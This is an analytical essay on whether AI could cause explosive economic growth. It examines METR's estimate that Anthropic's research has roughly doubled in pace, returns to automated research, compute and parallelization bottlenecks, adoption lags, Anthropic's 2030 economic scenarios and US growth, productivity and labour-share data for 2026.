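*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, points out that housing, energy, transport and health care, all strictly regulated, make up more than a third of American GDP. It also notes that London's Underground still pays train drivers nearly twice the national median, decades after technology could have replaced some or all of their work. If such sectors stayed as they are while everything else, two thirds of GDP, became free and unlimited, Jones and Tonetti's formula with σ at 0.3 gives a rise in output of about 60%. Over 15 years that would add roughly 3 percentage points a year to growth, which is close to Moll and Imas's baseline. This rough calculation shows how much slow adoption in a third of the economy could limit growth even if AI succeeded everywhere else. The essay's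 technical doubts now look weaker, especially its suggestion that methods of the time might soon reach their limits.

The best answer to the argument from messy, unreliable performance is that rapid progress could soon make up for it. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that real-world messiness may reduce the length of task AI can handle by a constant factor. If AI could handle tasks only a tenth as long in real workplaces as in tests, and that length doubled every six months, its workplace performance would lag its test performance by 20 months. A hundredfold reduction would make the lag 40 months, which is still much shorter than decades. But nobody has shown that the factor is constant, and these calculations cover only what AI can do. Laws, contracts and habits would add further delays.

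AI companies also face few of these obstacles when they use AI in their own research. If that research produced far better AI, the new systems might do much of the work of adapting firms to AI, such as redesigning workflows or building software that connects AI to a firm's records. People had to do the adapting themselves when firms adopted electricity. The new systems still could not pass laws or shorten clinical trials.

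Ordinary news about AI does little to settle this disagreement. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor found it strange that disappointment with GPT-5 had brought them supporters, since one product should hardly change anyone's view of the next few decades. By the same reasoning, an impressive model should not change it much either. They acknowledge that each worldview can seem self-evident to the people who hold it. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the two sides disagree less about the technology than about how technological change works and over what period to judge it. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) reports that the camps stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they start from different beliefs.

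Low use of AI in most firms fits the normal-technology view, but people who expect rapid change could expect the same at this stage. Rapid change in the most cautious parts of the economy would be much stronger evidence against the normal-technology view. Examples would be hospitals letting AI treat patients unsupervised within two or three years of AI becoming able to do so, or new firms run almost entirely by AI taking over whole industries before established companies could adapt.

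## Would automated research speed up or stall?

Forecasters who expect explosive growth and economists who expect a slow rise disagree first about whether automated AI research would keep speeding up or level off after a burst. AI companies have now automated enough of their research to provide some evidence, but most of it shows how much AI speeds up research today. Only a little bears on whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups.

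### Anthropic's doubled pace

The most direct estimate, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, and plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

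The part of the calculation that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure drops to 1.4 when every developer's models are included. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

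It is also unclear whether AI progress has become steadily faster or has jumped once. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores of public models alone would fit a single jump in early 2026, when Anthropic built its much stronger Mythos model, with the same rate of progress before and after. Scores for unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that reading. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, redraws METR's chart and gets a good fit from a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the old one. The difference matters for forecasts because a steeper slope, unlike a single jump, would keep adding to AI's gains over the old trend.

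METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, but think other factors played a larger part in late 2025. A productive new method can speed up progress without help from AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

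Lifland and colleagues attribute a factor of 1.7 to AI alone. That figure follows if the overall pace doubled, AI caused 80% of the doubling, and the causes multiply, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74 and everything else contributes a factor of 1.15. With the same 80% share, AI's factor would be 1.23 if the overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one, and 2.4 if it were 3 times. If AI caused half of a doubling, its factor would be 1.4.

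Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR's staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The remaining evidence is mainly the benchmark trend, which does not by itself show what caused it. The 80% is therefore a judgement by people who saw the evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations.

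Anthropic's own figures had been close to METR's for some months. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company gave a central estimate just below two in its private report and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. The private estimate is closer to METR's than the public wording suggested, though both depend on Anthropic's records.

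### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why AI must be speeding up individual researchers by much more than a factor of two. She did not work on METR's assessment. Her starting point is that AI's abilities depend on effective compute, the computing power used in training adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

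Researchers improve only the software. If software normally provides two thirds of the growth in effective compute, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, software has to improve 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. If it normally provides half, it has to improve three times as fast. Because AI may not account for all of the change, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and experimental computing power matter equally, then

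research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If the second input stays the same, making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour every month. Cotra estimates that roughly ten times as much labour is needed, with a wide margin of error. She compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which would achieve more than a team ten times as large because a large team has to coordinate.

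Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits. This is weaker support than it looks, because the fit depends on assuming that labour and computing power matter equally. Making software progress three times as fast would take only about five times as much labour if labour accounted for 70% of research effort, but 39 times as much if it accounted for 30%.

### Why surveys and experiments disagree

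Reported uplift rose quickly across Anthropic's earlier surveys. The AI Futures Project cites a median of 1.25 for coding in September 2025 and an average of 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus one thus grew twelvefold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. However, the two surveys are not directly comparable. The first covered some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, who probably gained more than their colleagues. The second used a geometric mean, which very high answers can raise more than they would a median.

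Staff who build AI may well overestimate how much it helps them. A constant bias would not affect the trend. If people had claimed three times the true gain in both surveys, the true figure would have risen from 0.08 to 1, still a twelvefold rise. But if they had exaggerated threefold only in the second survey, the true rise would be fourfold and the doubling time 3.5 months instead of two. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic staff survey from early 2026 for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk.

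Controlled experiments have found much smaller effects. In early 2025, METR randomly decided, task by task, whether experienced open-source developers could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR began a second study with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). AI reduced working time by 18%, a speed-up of about 1.2 times, for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by 4% for the new recruits. Neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from no effect.

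METR considers the later numbers unreliable and probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours but take him 20 on his own. Holding back even a few tasks can hide a real speed-up. For example, if a developer has ten tasks of ten hours each, and AI cuts two of them to one hour each but doesn't speed up the other eight, the true speed-up is 100 hours divided by 82, or about 1.2. If the developer keeps those two tasks out of the study, the measured speed-up is zero. Other developers declined to take part at all, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

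Surveys err in the other direction, partly because people report how much faster they work rather than how much more valuable their output is. A later questionnaire by METR (2026) separates the two. A researcher who now makes ten charts in the time that one used to take can honestly report a tenfold speed-up, but nine of those charts may not have been worth making before. Part of the gap between surveys and experiments probably reflects a real difference in speed-up, because the experiments tested the public AI of 2025 on volunteers' software projects, while the latest survey answers come from people using unreleased models in late 2026.

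The amount of code people produce is a check that does not rely on anyone's impressions. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa of METR put this figure into several economic models (Kwa 2026), and in all of them coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's day and every line of code needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning. If coding then took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work, and the amount of code could at most double. An eightfold increase means that researchers can partly substitute code for other work, perhaps by trying more ideas instead of thinking longer about each, or that much of the new code is worth less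 than the old.

Kwa rules out the second possibility by assuming that each line of code is as good as before and no more long-winded. Evidence from other firms gives some reason to doubt that. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding became more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise as much. With AI agents, reviewers took longer to check new code, made more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Anthropic may have eased this bottleneck by letting AI do more of the reviewing, but new code still has to be checked before it counts as progress.

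METR piloted a better design in late 2026, described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of working time to make the same AI training script run faster, and were randomly assigned either Anthropic's Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach what the other group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Participants didn't have to work without AI and couldn't hold back tasks. The pilot compared two generations of AI on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure the total uplift. It suggests, however, that a single change of model can matter more than the whole effect of AI in the 2025 experiments.

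### How well research effort pays

Even a large uplift could be a one-off gain. Whether AI research can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips depends on its returns, *r*. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles, which equals λ/β for software in the idea production function. If machines do all the research and nothing else limits progress, it accelerates when *r* is above one and slows when *r* is below one.

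Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimates that software efficiency has been doubling about 1.33 times a year and the number of staff at leading AI companies has been doubling about 1.24 times a year, which gives an *r* of 1.07. He compares this with earlier estimates by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho; Ho and Whitfill; Davidson and Houlden; and Eth and Davidson.

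| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | – | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

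All the central values are far above the one third that economists find for the economy as a whole, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above one. The estimates vary partly because they cover different fields and partly because they define efficiency differently. Most measure how much computing power it takes to *train* a model to a given standard. Tadepalli mainly uses the cost of *running* a model, because that determines how many machine researchers a company can afford. His preferred figure is based on the falling prices at which open-weight models reach a fixed score on a science test, and it covers few models and a short period. Estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten across sources.

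The measure of research effort is no more reliable. A headcount gives a new graduate and a leading researcher equal weight and omits the computing power that researchers used. Some improvements also appear only when models become larger. In historical data, those gains would look like the result of researchers' effort, although growing computing power made them possible. Such gains would run out if the number of chips stopped growing.

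METR's finding is only indirect evidence on this question. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort makes AI more capable. If AI caused most of the recent acceleration, the first stage is much stronger than he had thought. If it did not, people made faster progress with about the same effort, so the third stage must be stronger. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up therefore has some reason to think the loop is more powerful, even if they doubt METR's 80% figure. Davidson still thinks the evidence for an explosion is far from overwhelming, and that there is stronger evidence for early full automation than for what would happen afterwards.

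### Experiments that need chips

Machine researchers would still have to test their ideas, and companies cannot add chips as fast as they can copy software. The effect of this constraint depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research labour and computing power for experiments. If σ is below one, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, however much labour is added. When experiments account for half the cost of research, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2 if σ is 0.5, 2.8 if σ is 0.6, and 5 if σ is 0.7. Tadepalli reports that published estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution.

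Davidson argues that METR's finding rules out the strictest version of this limit. AI has made labour grow much faster at Anthropic, computing power has not kept pace, and progress has still roughly doubled. Cotra calculates that software is improving two to three times as fast as before, so a limit of two looks doubtful. A limit of three or five would fit the data, because companies would not have reached it yet. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the coming year, but its analysis of bottlenecks is among the passages Anthropic removed.

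Even with σ equal to one, the need for experiments can turn an explosion into steady progress. The table compares research that needs only labour with research in which labour and experiments matter equally. Both cases start from Ho and Whitfill's central value for language models, an *r* of 1.89, which is well above the threshold. In both, machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, λ is one, and software efficiency takes six months to double the first time.

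| | Labour only | Labour and experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in research effort when software efficiency doubles | 2 times | 1.41 times |
| Time for the first doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Time for the second | 4.3 months | 6.1 months |
| Time for the third | 3.1 months | 6.2 months |
| Time for the fifth | 1.6 months | 6.5 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 21 months | 66 months |

If experiments matter as much as labour, more efficient software adds only half as much to the growth of research effort. This halves the effective return from 1.89 to 0.95, so each doubling of efficiency takes 2% longer than the last. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, then take five and a half years, compared with less than two at a return of 1.89. A real company would keep buying chips, so progress could still be rapid, but software improvements alone would not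 keep it accelerating.

The second column may be too pessimistic, because better software also reduces the computing power that some experiments need. If every doubling of efficiency let the same chips run twice as many equally useful experiments, the limit would disappear and the first column would apply. Small tests probably do need less computing power as software improves. Tests of whether a method still works in the largest models may not, since companies tend to use efficiency gains to build larger models rather than to spend less on them.

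### Research that cannot be divided

The usual equations set no limit on how fast progress can go if there are enough researchers. With λ at one half, 100 times as many researchers find ideas ten times as fast, and a million times as many find them a thousand times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of engineers will double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

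He proposes that at any moment people can use only a limited amount of research effort productively. The limit depends on "parallelization technology", the tools for dividing up work, coordinating it and combining the results. An accurate simulator of the factory would raise the limit, because engineers could test many changes at once. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents is another example of this technology.

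Adding researchers can speed up AI research only so much, for two reasons. First, training runs and experiments contain steps that have to wait for earlier ones, and extra chips allow more runs but do not make any one of them shorter. Suppose a project takes one worker 1,000 days, of which 100 days' work must happen in sequence. Ten workers could finish it in 190 days and 1,000 workers in about 101, but no number of workers could finish it in less than 100. Second, researchers must avoid repeating one another's work. Copies of one AI model share the same blind spots, so a million of them may try much the same ideas. In other ways they are easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything the others know. Trammell expects a large gain when machines take over, though it would come only once.

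The outcome depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of machine researchers, the usual prediction holds. If it rises more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain steady growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. An *r* above one is then necessary for an explosion but not sufficient.

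Trammell's argument is mainly a reason to distrust dates that forecasters have derived from past growth, because a limit that never mattered with a few thousand researchers could matter a great deal with a few million. He does not claim that the limit will hold research back. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more, and hardly anyone has measured how the limit changes. Machine researchers could become cleverer as well as more numerous, which would speed up work that only one of them can do at a time.

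### Cheaper research and new abilities

Models of self-improving software usually represent better AI as a larger quantity of AI. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, how much research AI does per chip on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all.

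To keep accelerating, research needs AI both to become cheaper and to learn new tasks. If AI only becomes cheaper, the tasks that still need people hold research back. With σ between research tasks at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, unlimited AI labour on half of all tasks would raise research effort about sixfold, and on 80% of them about 60-fold. Effort would then stop rising until AI learned new tasks. If AI only learns new tasks, the same chips are spread over more work, so each task gets less computing power. Progress keeps accelerating only if both kinds of return are above one.

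The return on efficiency is the 1.07 given above. Tadepalli estimates the return on capability from METR's time horizon, assuming that an AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculates from the lengths of METR's own tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. If people did 40% of the work, for example, one doubling would leave them 16% and the next about 6%. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software. Together these figures give a return on capability of 3.45.

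All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from the plausible ranges. The returns to capability and efficiency both exceeded one in 49% of them, and only the return to capability did in another 37%. He warns that the 49% describes the spread of the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the combinations. None of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

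The high return on capability probably deserves less weight than the doubtful one on efficiency. An experienced person may need only ten minutes to choose a good research question, yet this is harder for AI than many tasks that take people days. Task length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty for the tasks that AI may learn last. Still, changing a single input is unlikely to overturn the result. The return stays at about 1.4 if either the task lengths or σ is set to the least favourable value in its range, and it falls below one only if both are. The model also leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training runs, and including them would make an explosion less likely.

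### Evidence that would decide these questions

Anthropic could settle much of the argument about its pace by publishing the withheld evidence or letting other evaluators examine it. Otherwise, the answer will eventually show in the index of its models' scores. The pace should rise well above twice the old rate during 2027, without faster growth in computing power, if AI's contribution is compounding, and should fall back if Mythos was a lucky jump.

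To measure uplift, METR's pilot would need to run for weeks instead of hours, on research projects with no obvious score. Some participants would use AI from 2024 and be paid enough not to drop out. Experts would judge the value of the results without knowing which AI each participant had used.

To estimate the returns to research, Tadepalli wants a yearly record of the cost of getting the same work out of the leading models and the effort that went into reducing it. In his simulations, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs combined. Companies have these figures for their own models but rarely publish them.

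A company could test how much research depends on chips by giving similar teams the same AI agents but different budgets for experiments, then giving other teams more agents but the same budget. If ten times as much AI labour made a team about three times as fast, labour and experiments would matter equally, as Cotra assumes. If a team never became more than twice as fast, however many agents it had, adding agents would soon stop helping unless the company also added chips.

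Trammell proposes a similar experiment on dividing up research. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would work for a fixed time on one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently. The present limit would be the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how fast that limit can rise, which matters more than its present level.

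Anthropic has divided its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes and rated how far AI has automated it, but it has published only the totals. If it published the full list and updated it every few months, outsiders would have the best evidence of whether AI was still taking over new kinds of research or only doing more of the kinds it could already do, at lower cost.

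## How quickly do new abilities turn into output?

A new ability raises GDP only when people put it to work, however fast AI research goes. Those who expect explosive growth mostly think this will take a few years, while those who expect a slow rise think it will take decades. American economic data cannot yet show who is right, because AI still does very little of the country's work. In Anthropic's economic scenarios, Korinek and colleagues chose starting values that put AI's share of paid work at 1.4% in mid-2026.

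### From a new ability to a change in GDP

To raise output, AI has to do a task more cheaply than a person, including the cost of dealing with its mistakes. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour takes an hour to write a report. An AI agent drafts it for $3, the employee spends 20 minutes checking the draft, and one draft in five is so poor that she has to write the report from scratch. The average cost is $3 + $20 + $12 = $35, a saving of 42%. If the agent were free, the saving would only rise to 47%. Once AI is this cheap, further savings depend on making it reliable enough to need less checking.

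Firms have to adopt a new AI ability before it can add to their output. In late 2025, 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI, according to Census Bureau research that Korinek and colleagues cite. These figures overstate AI's part in production, because a firm counts as a user even if only one department uses AI for a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the work within the tasks it affected.

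Faster work on one task may achieve little until a firm reorganises the rest of its work. If junior lawyers draft contracts twice as fast but the partners review them at the old speed, drafts pile up. The firm gains only when it changes how it reviews contracts, finds more clients or employs fewer juniors. Automated work also requires chips, data centres and electricity, and expanding their supply takes time.

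Finally, software cannot do physical work. It might halve the time it takes to design a bridge, but it would not make the concrete set faster. About 38% of American workers are in occupations such as construction, cleaning and transport, which the Anthropic model treats as unaffected by AI.

Ability and adoption multiply each other:

AI's share of work = share of tasks AI affects × share of the work in those tasks that people do with AI

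If AI could do half of all tasks but people used it for only a fifth of those tasks, it would do 10% of all tasks. A much better model could therefore leave output almost unchanged for a while.

### Why measured productivity can lag

Adopting a technology often lowers output before raising it. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and it assigns ten of them to spend a year redesigning its work around AI. The firm produces only 90 units that year, so its measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten have built something valuable that national statistics do not count as investment. The next year, all 100 employees use the new system and produce 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the new method is only 20% better than the old one.

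The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. Official figures understate productivity growth while firms are making the hidden investment and overstate it when the investment pays off. The three economists calculated that counting the hidden investment connected with computers and software would put American productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure.

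The J-curve means that weak productivity data are compatible with a powerful technology. The statistics for 2026 could easily miss a modest gain from AI for this reason, but they could not miss explosive growth. Concealing one percentage point of growth in a year requires unmeasured investment to *rise* by about 1% of output, which is roughly $300 billion in the United States. Concealing ten points would require a rise of about $3 trillion in a single year.

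GDP also leaves out most unpaid activity. Someone who does her taxes with a chatbot instead of paying an accountant $300 is better off, but GDP falls unless she spends the money on something else. Korinek and colleagues also assign no value to AI's use at home.

### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

The Anthropic model assumes that AI may take over or speed up the cognitive work done by the 62% of workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, but cannot affect the work everyone else does. All three scenarios start from the same position in mid-2026 but assume different values for 2030.

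| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work in those tasks done with AI | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| AI's share of all paid work | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where people use AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of that work AI does alone | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
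| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

The scenarios use an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, a value that originally comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the scenarios, uses a lower value, 0.3, in his work with Tonetti. At 0.5, when AI saves labour on a task that people still do, half of the saved labour goes into doing more of that task and the other half moves to other jobs.

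| Result in 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Pay in cognitive jobs, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Pay in other jobs, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

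In the extreme scenario, total factor productivity is only 13% higher than without AI. More than half of the gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have without AI, so the owners of capital receive nearly the whole gain.

The results therefore depend on how readily investors supply more capital, and the speed at which companies can build data centres and power stations matters almost as much as what AI can do. In the model, the capital stock is assumed to grow by 3% for every 1% rise in the return on it. If it grew by only 1%, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%, and average pay would be 9% lower instead of 10% higher. With unlimited capital at today's return, GDP would be 43% higher.

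The 15% growth rate describes how fast the economy moves towards a higher level of output while AI spreads, and the model gives no reason for it to last. Even if people used AI for all cognitive work, with the gains assumed for 2030, productivity in the model would be only about 30% higher than without AI. Growth could stay in double digits for long only if something outside the model, such as robots or much faster research, sustained it.

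Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, as it does in its leaders' forecasts, and it says it will use its economic research to shape the policies it proposes. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* puts American GDP at $44.4 trillion, at 2025 prices, in its extreme scenario, which matches the $44 trillion economy that Jack Clark described to the International Monetary Fund in October. Korinek and colleagues give none of the scenarios a probability, but people can easily mistake a figure from the extreme one for a forecast.

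In the scenarios' favour, their equations and inputs are public, and anyone can change the main inputs with an online tool. Outside reviewers included sceptics such as Acemoglu and Moll, though Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. Some reviewers thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what was already visible in the data. In *A new Anthropic model seeks to test …*, Clark told NPR that he expects AI to improve very fast but spread more slowly than people think.

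### Why faster research adds less than 1%

In all three scenarios, faster research raises labour productivity by less than 1% by 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas ends up only 0.6% larger than it would have been without AI. These effects are small largely because of how the model treats research, though they seem to conflict with the view that automated research would make growth explode.

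In the model, research spending is the same share of GDP with or without AI, so research effort rises only as much as GDP does. In the extreme scenario, that is 32% by 2030 and much less in the years before. This raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and only towards the end of the period.

The small effect mostly reflects an assumption that AI will not increase research effort by much, rather than diminishing returns. If research effort had doubled in mid-2026 and stayed there, the model's own equation would make the stock of ideas about 5% larger by 2030. A tenfold increase would make it about 36% larger.

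Korinek and colleagues justify this by saying they expect physical tasks to hold research back. That is reasonable for medicine or materials science, where someone has to run the experiments, but much less so for AI research. Cotra roughly estimates that without AI, Anthropic would have needed about ten times as much research labour to match its recent pace, though AI companies do only a small part of the world's research.

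The model also leaves out the feedback loops that the explosive forecasts depend on. New ideas make people more productive but do not improve AI, because the scenarios fix AI's progress in advance. If AI improved itself, the effect would already be in the extreme scenario's inputs, and the model would count it under automation instead of research. Nor does the model separate out research on software and chips, where Davidson and colleagues find the strongest feedback. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is probably a lower bound, and more than one reviewer thought it too low.

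Leaving out robots matters for the same reason. Capable robots could run experiments and build factories, which would relieve the physical bottleneck in both research and production. Pay in manual and other unexposed jobs also rises by a third in the extreme scenario because robots are left out. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model robotics, so their scenarios provide little evidence about the longer period over which Jones, Moll and Imas expect growth to pick up.

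### What American adults expect

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, through the polling company Morning Consult. The survey asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long displaced workers would take to find new jobs. Opinions differed widely. For example, 39% expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery on its own by 2030, while 40% thought it never would.

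Korinek and colleagues ran the model on each survey respondent's answers, so respondents didn't have to forecast GDP themselves. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher in 2030 than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. (Anthropic's web page gives 10%.) The middle half of the results ranged from 3% to 19%. The results include only the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030.

The match with the substantial scenario depends on which survey answers are used. The list of eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71% of cognitive work by 2030. But when the survey asked people in cognitive jobs about their own working hours, the median answer was 27%. With that figure, AI would affect about 17% of all tasks, fewer than in the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or a short list of tasks may make jobs look simpler than they are. Either way,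 the survey measures what the public believes and is weak evidence of what AI will do.

### Growth and productivity in 2026

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second (Brown 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). At first sight this looks like the start of an acceleration. The first official estimate put growth at 3.4%, with investment rising at an annual rate of 37.4% in information-processing equipment and 9.6% in software (Wiseman 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*).

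However, building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the AI inside it is useful. Much of the equipment comes from abroad. When an American company imports a $30,000 chip, investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and GDP does not change until the chip produces something. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, noted that chip imports had held growth back and that data centres were displacing home building. Consumers were also spending freely, helped by tax cuts. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow and growth to fall back in 2027, according to Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026).

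Productivity is a better test, because it compares output with the hours people work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) shows output in nonfarm businesses rising at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter with no increase in hours. If this continued, the economy would be growing without more labour. Over the whole year, though, productivity rose by 2.4%, close to its average of 2.2% since 1947. The estimate for the quarter was 3.6% before revision, so a single quarter deserves little weight.

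Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.3% a year, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the gains so far to causes that predate AI (Roytburg, 2026, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*). Labour productivity also rises whenever workers have more equipment, even if the equipment replaces nobody.

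The 5.0% rise in productivity at nonfinancial corporations over the year is harder to dismiss. It was twice the rise in nonfarm businesses generally. Several years of growth at that rate, concentrated in the industries that use AI most, would be hard to explain by investment spending alone. Productivity fell slightly in manufacturing, where much of the work is physical.

### Pay and jobs

Workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The share had stayed between 60% and 65% for decades before it began to fall in 2001, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr pointed out in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). One would expect the share to fall if machines were replacing people, but most of this fall happened before today's AI existed.

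The recent decline has been faster. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, gives figures of 63.9% for early 2000 and 53.7% for early 2026, an average fall of about 0.4 points a year. The share then lost a full point in six months. In the substantial scenario it falls by about four points in three and a half years, so the latest pace is faster than that, though two quarters hardly make a trend. (The scenarios start from a conventional value of 60%, so only the changes are comparable.)

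Causes other than automation could also explain the fall in workers' share of output. Over the past year, output per hour rose 2.4%, but hourly pay rose only 0.7% after inflation. Automation can open such a gap, but so can prices that rise before wages catch up. Consumer prices were 3.8% higher in October than a year earlier, partly because of expensive energy. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) reports that economists disagree over how much automation, workers' weaker bargaining power and changes in how statisticians record business income each contributed to the long decline.

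Comparing pay in office and manual jobs would help to tell these causes apart. If AI were responsible, office pay should fall behind manual pay, as it does in the substantial and extreme scenarios. Weaker bargaining power or high inflation could hold back both.

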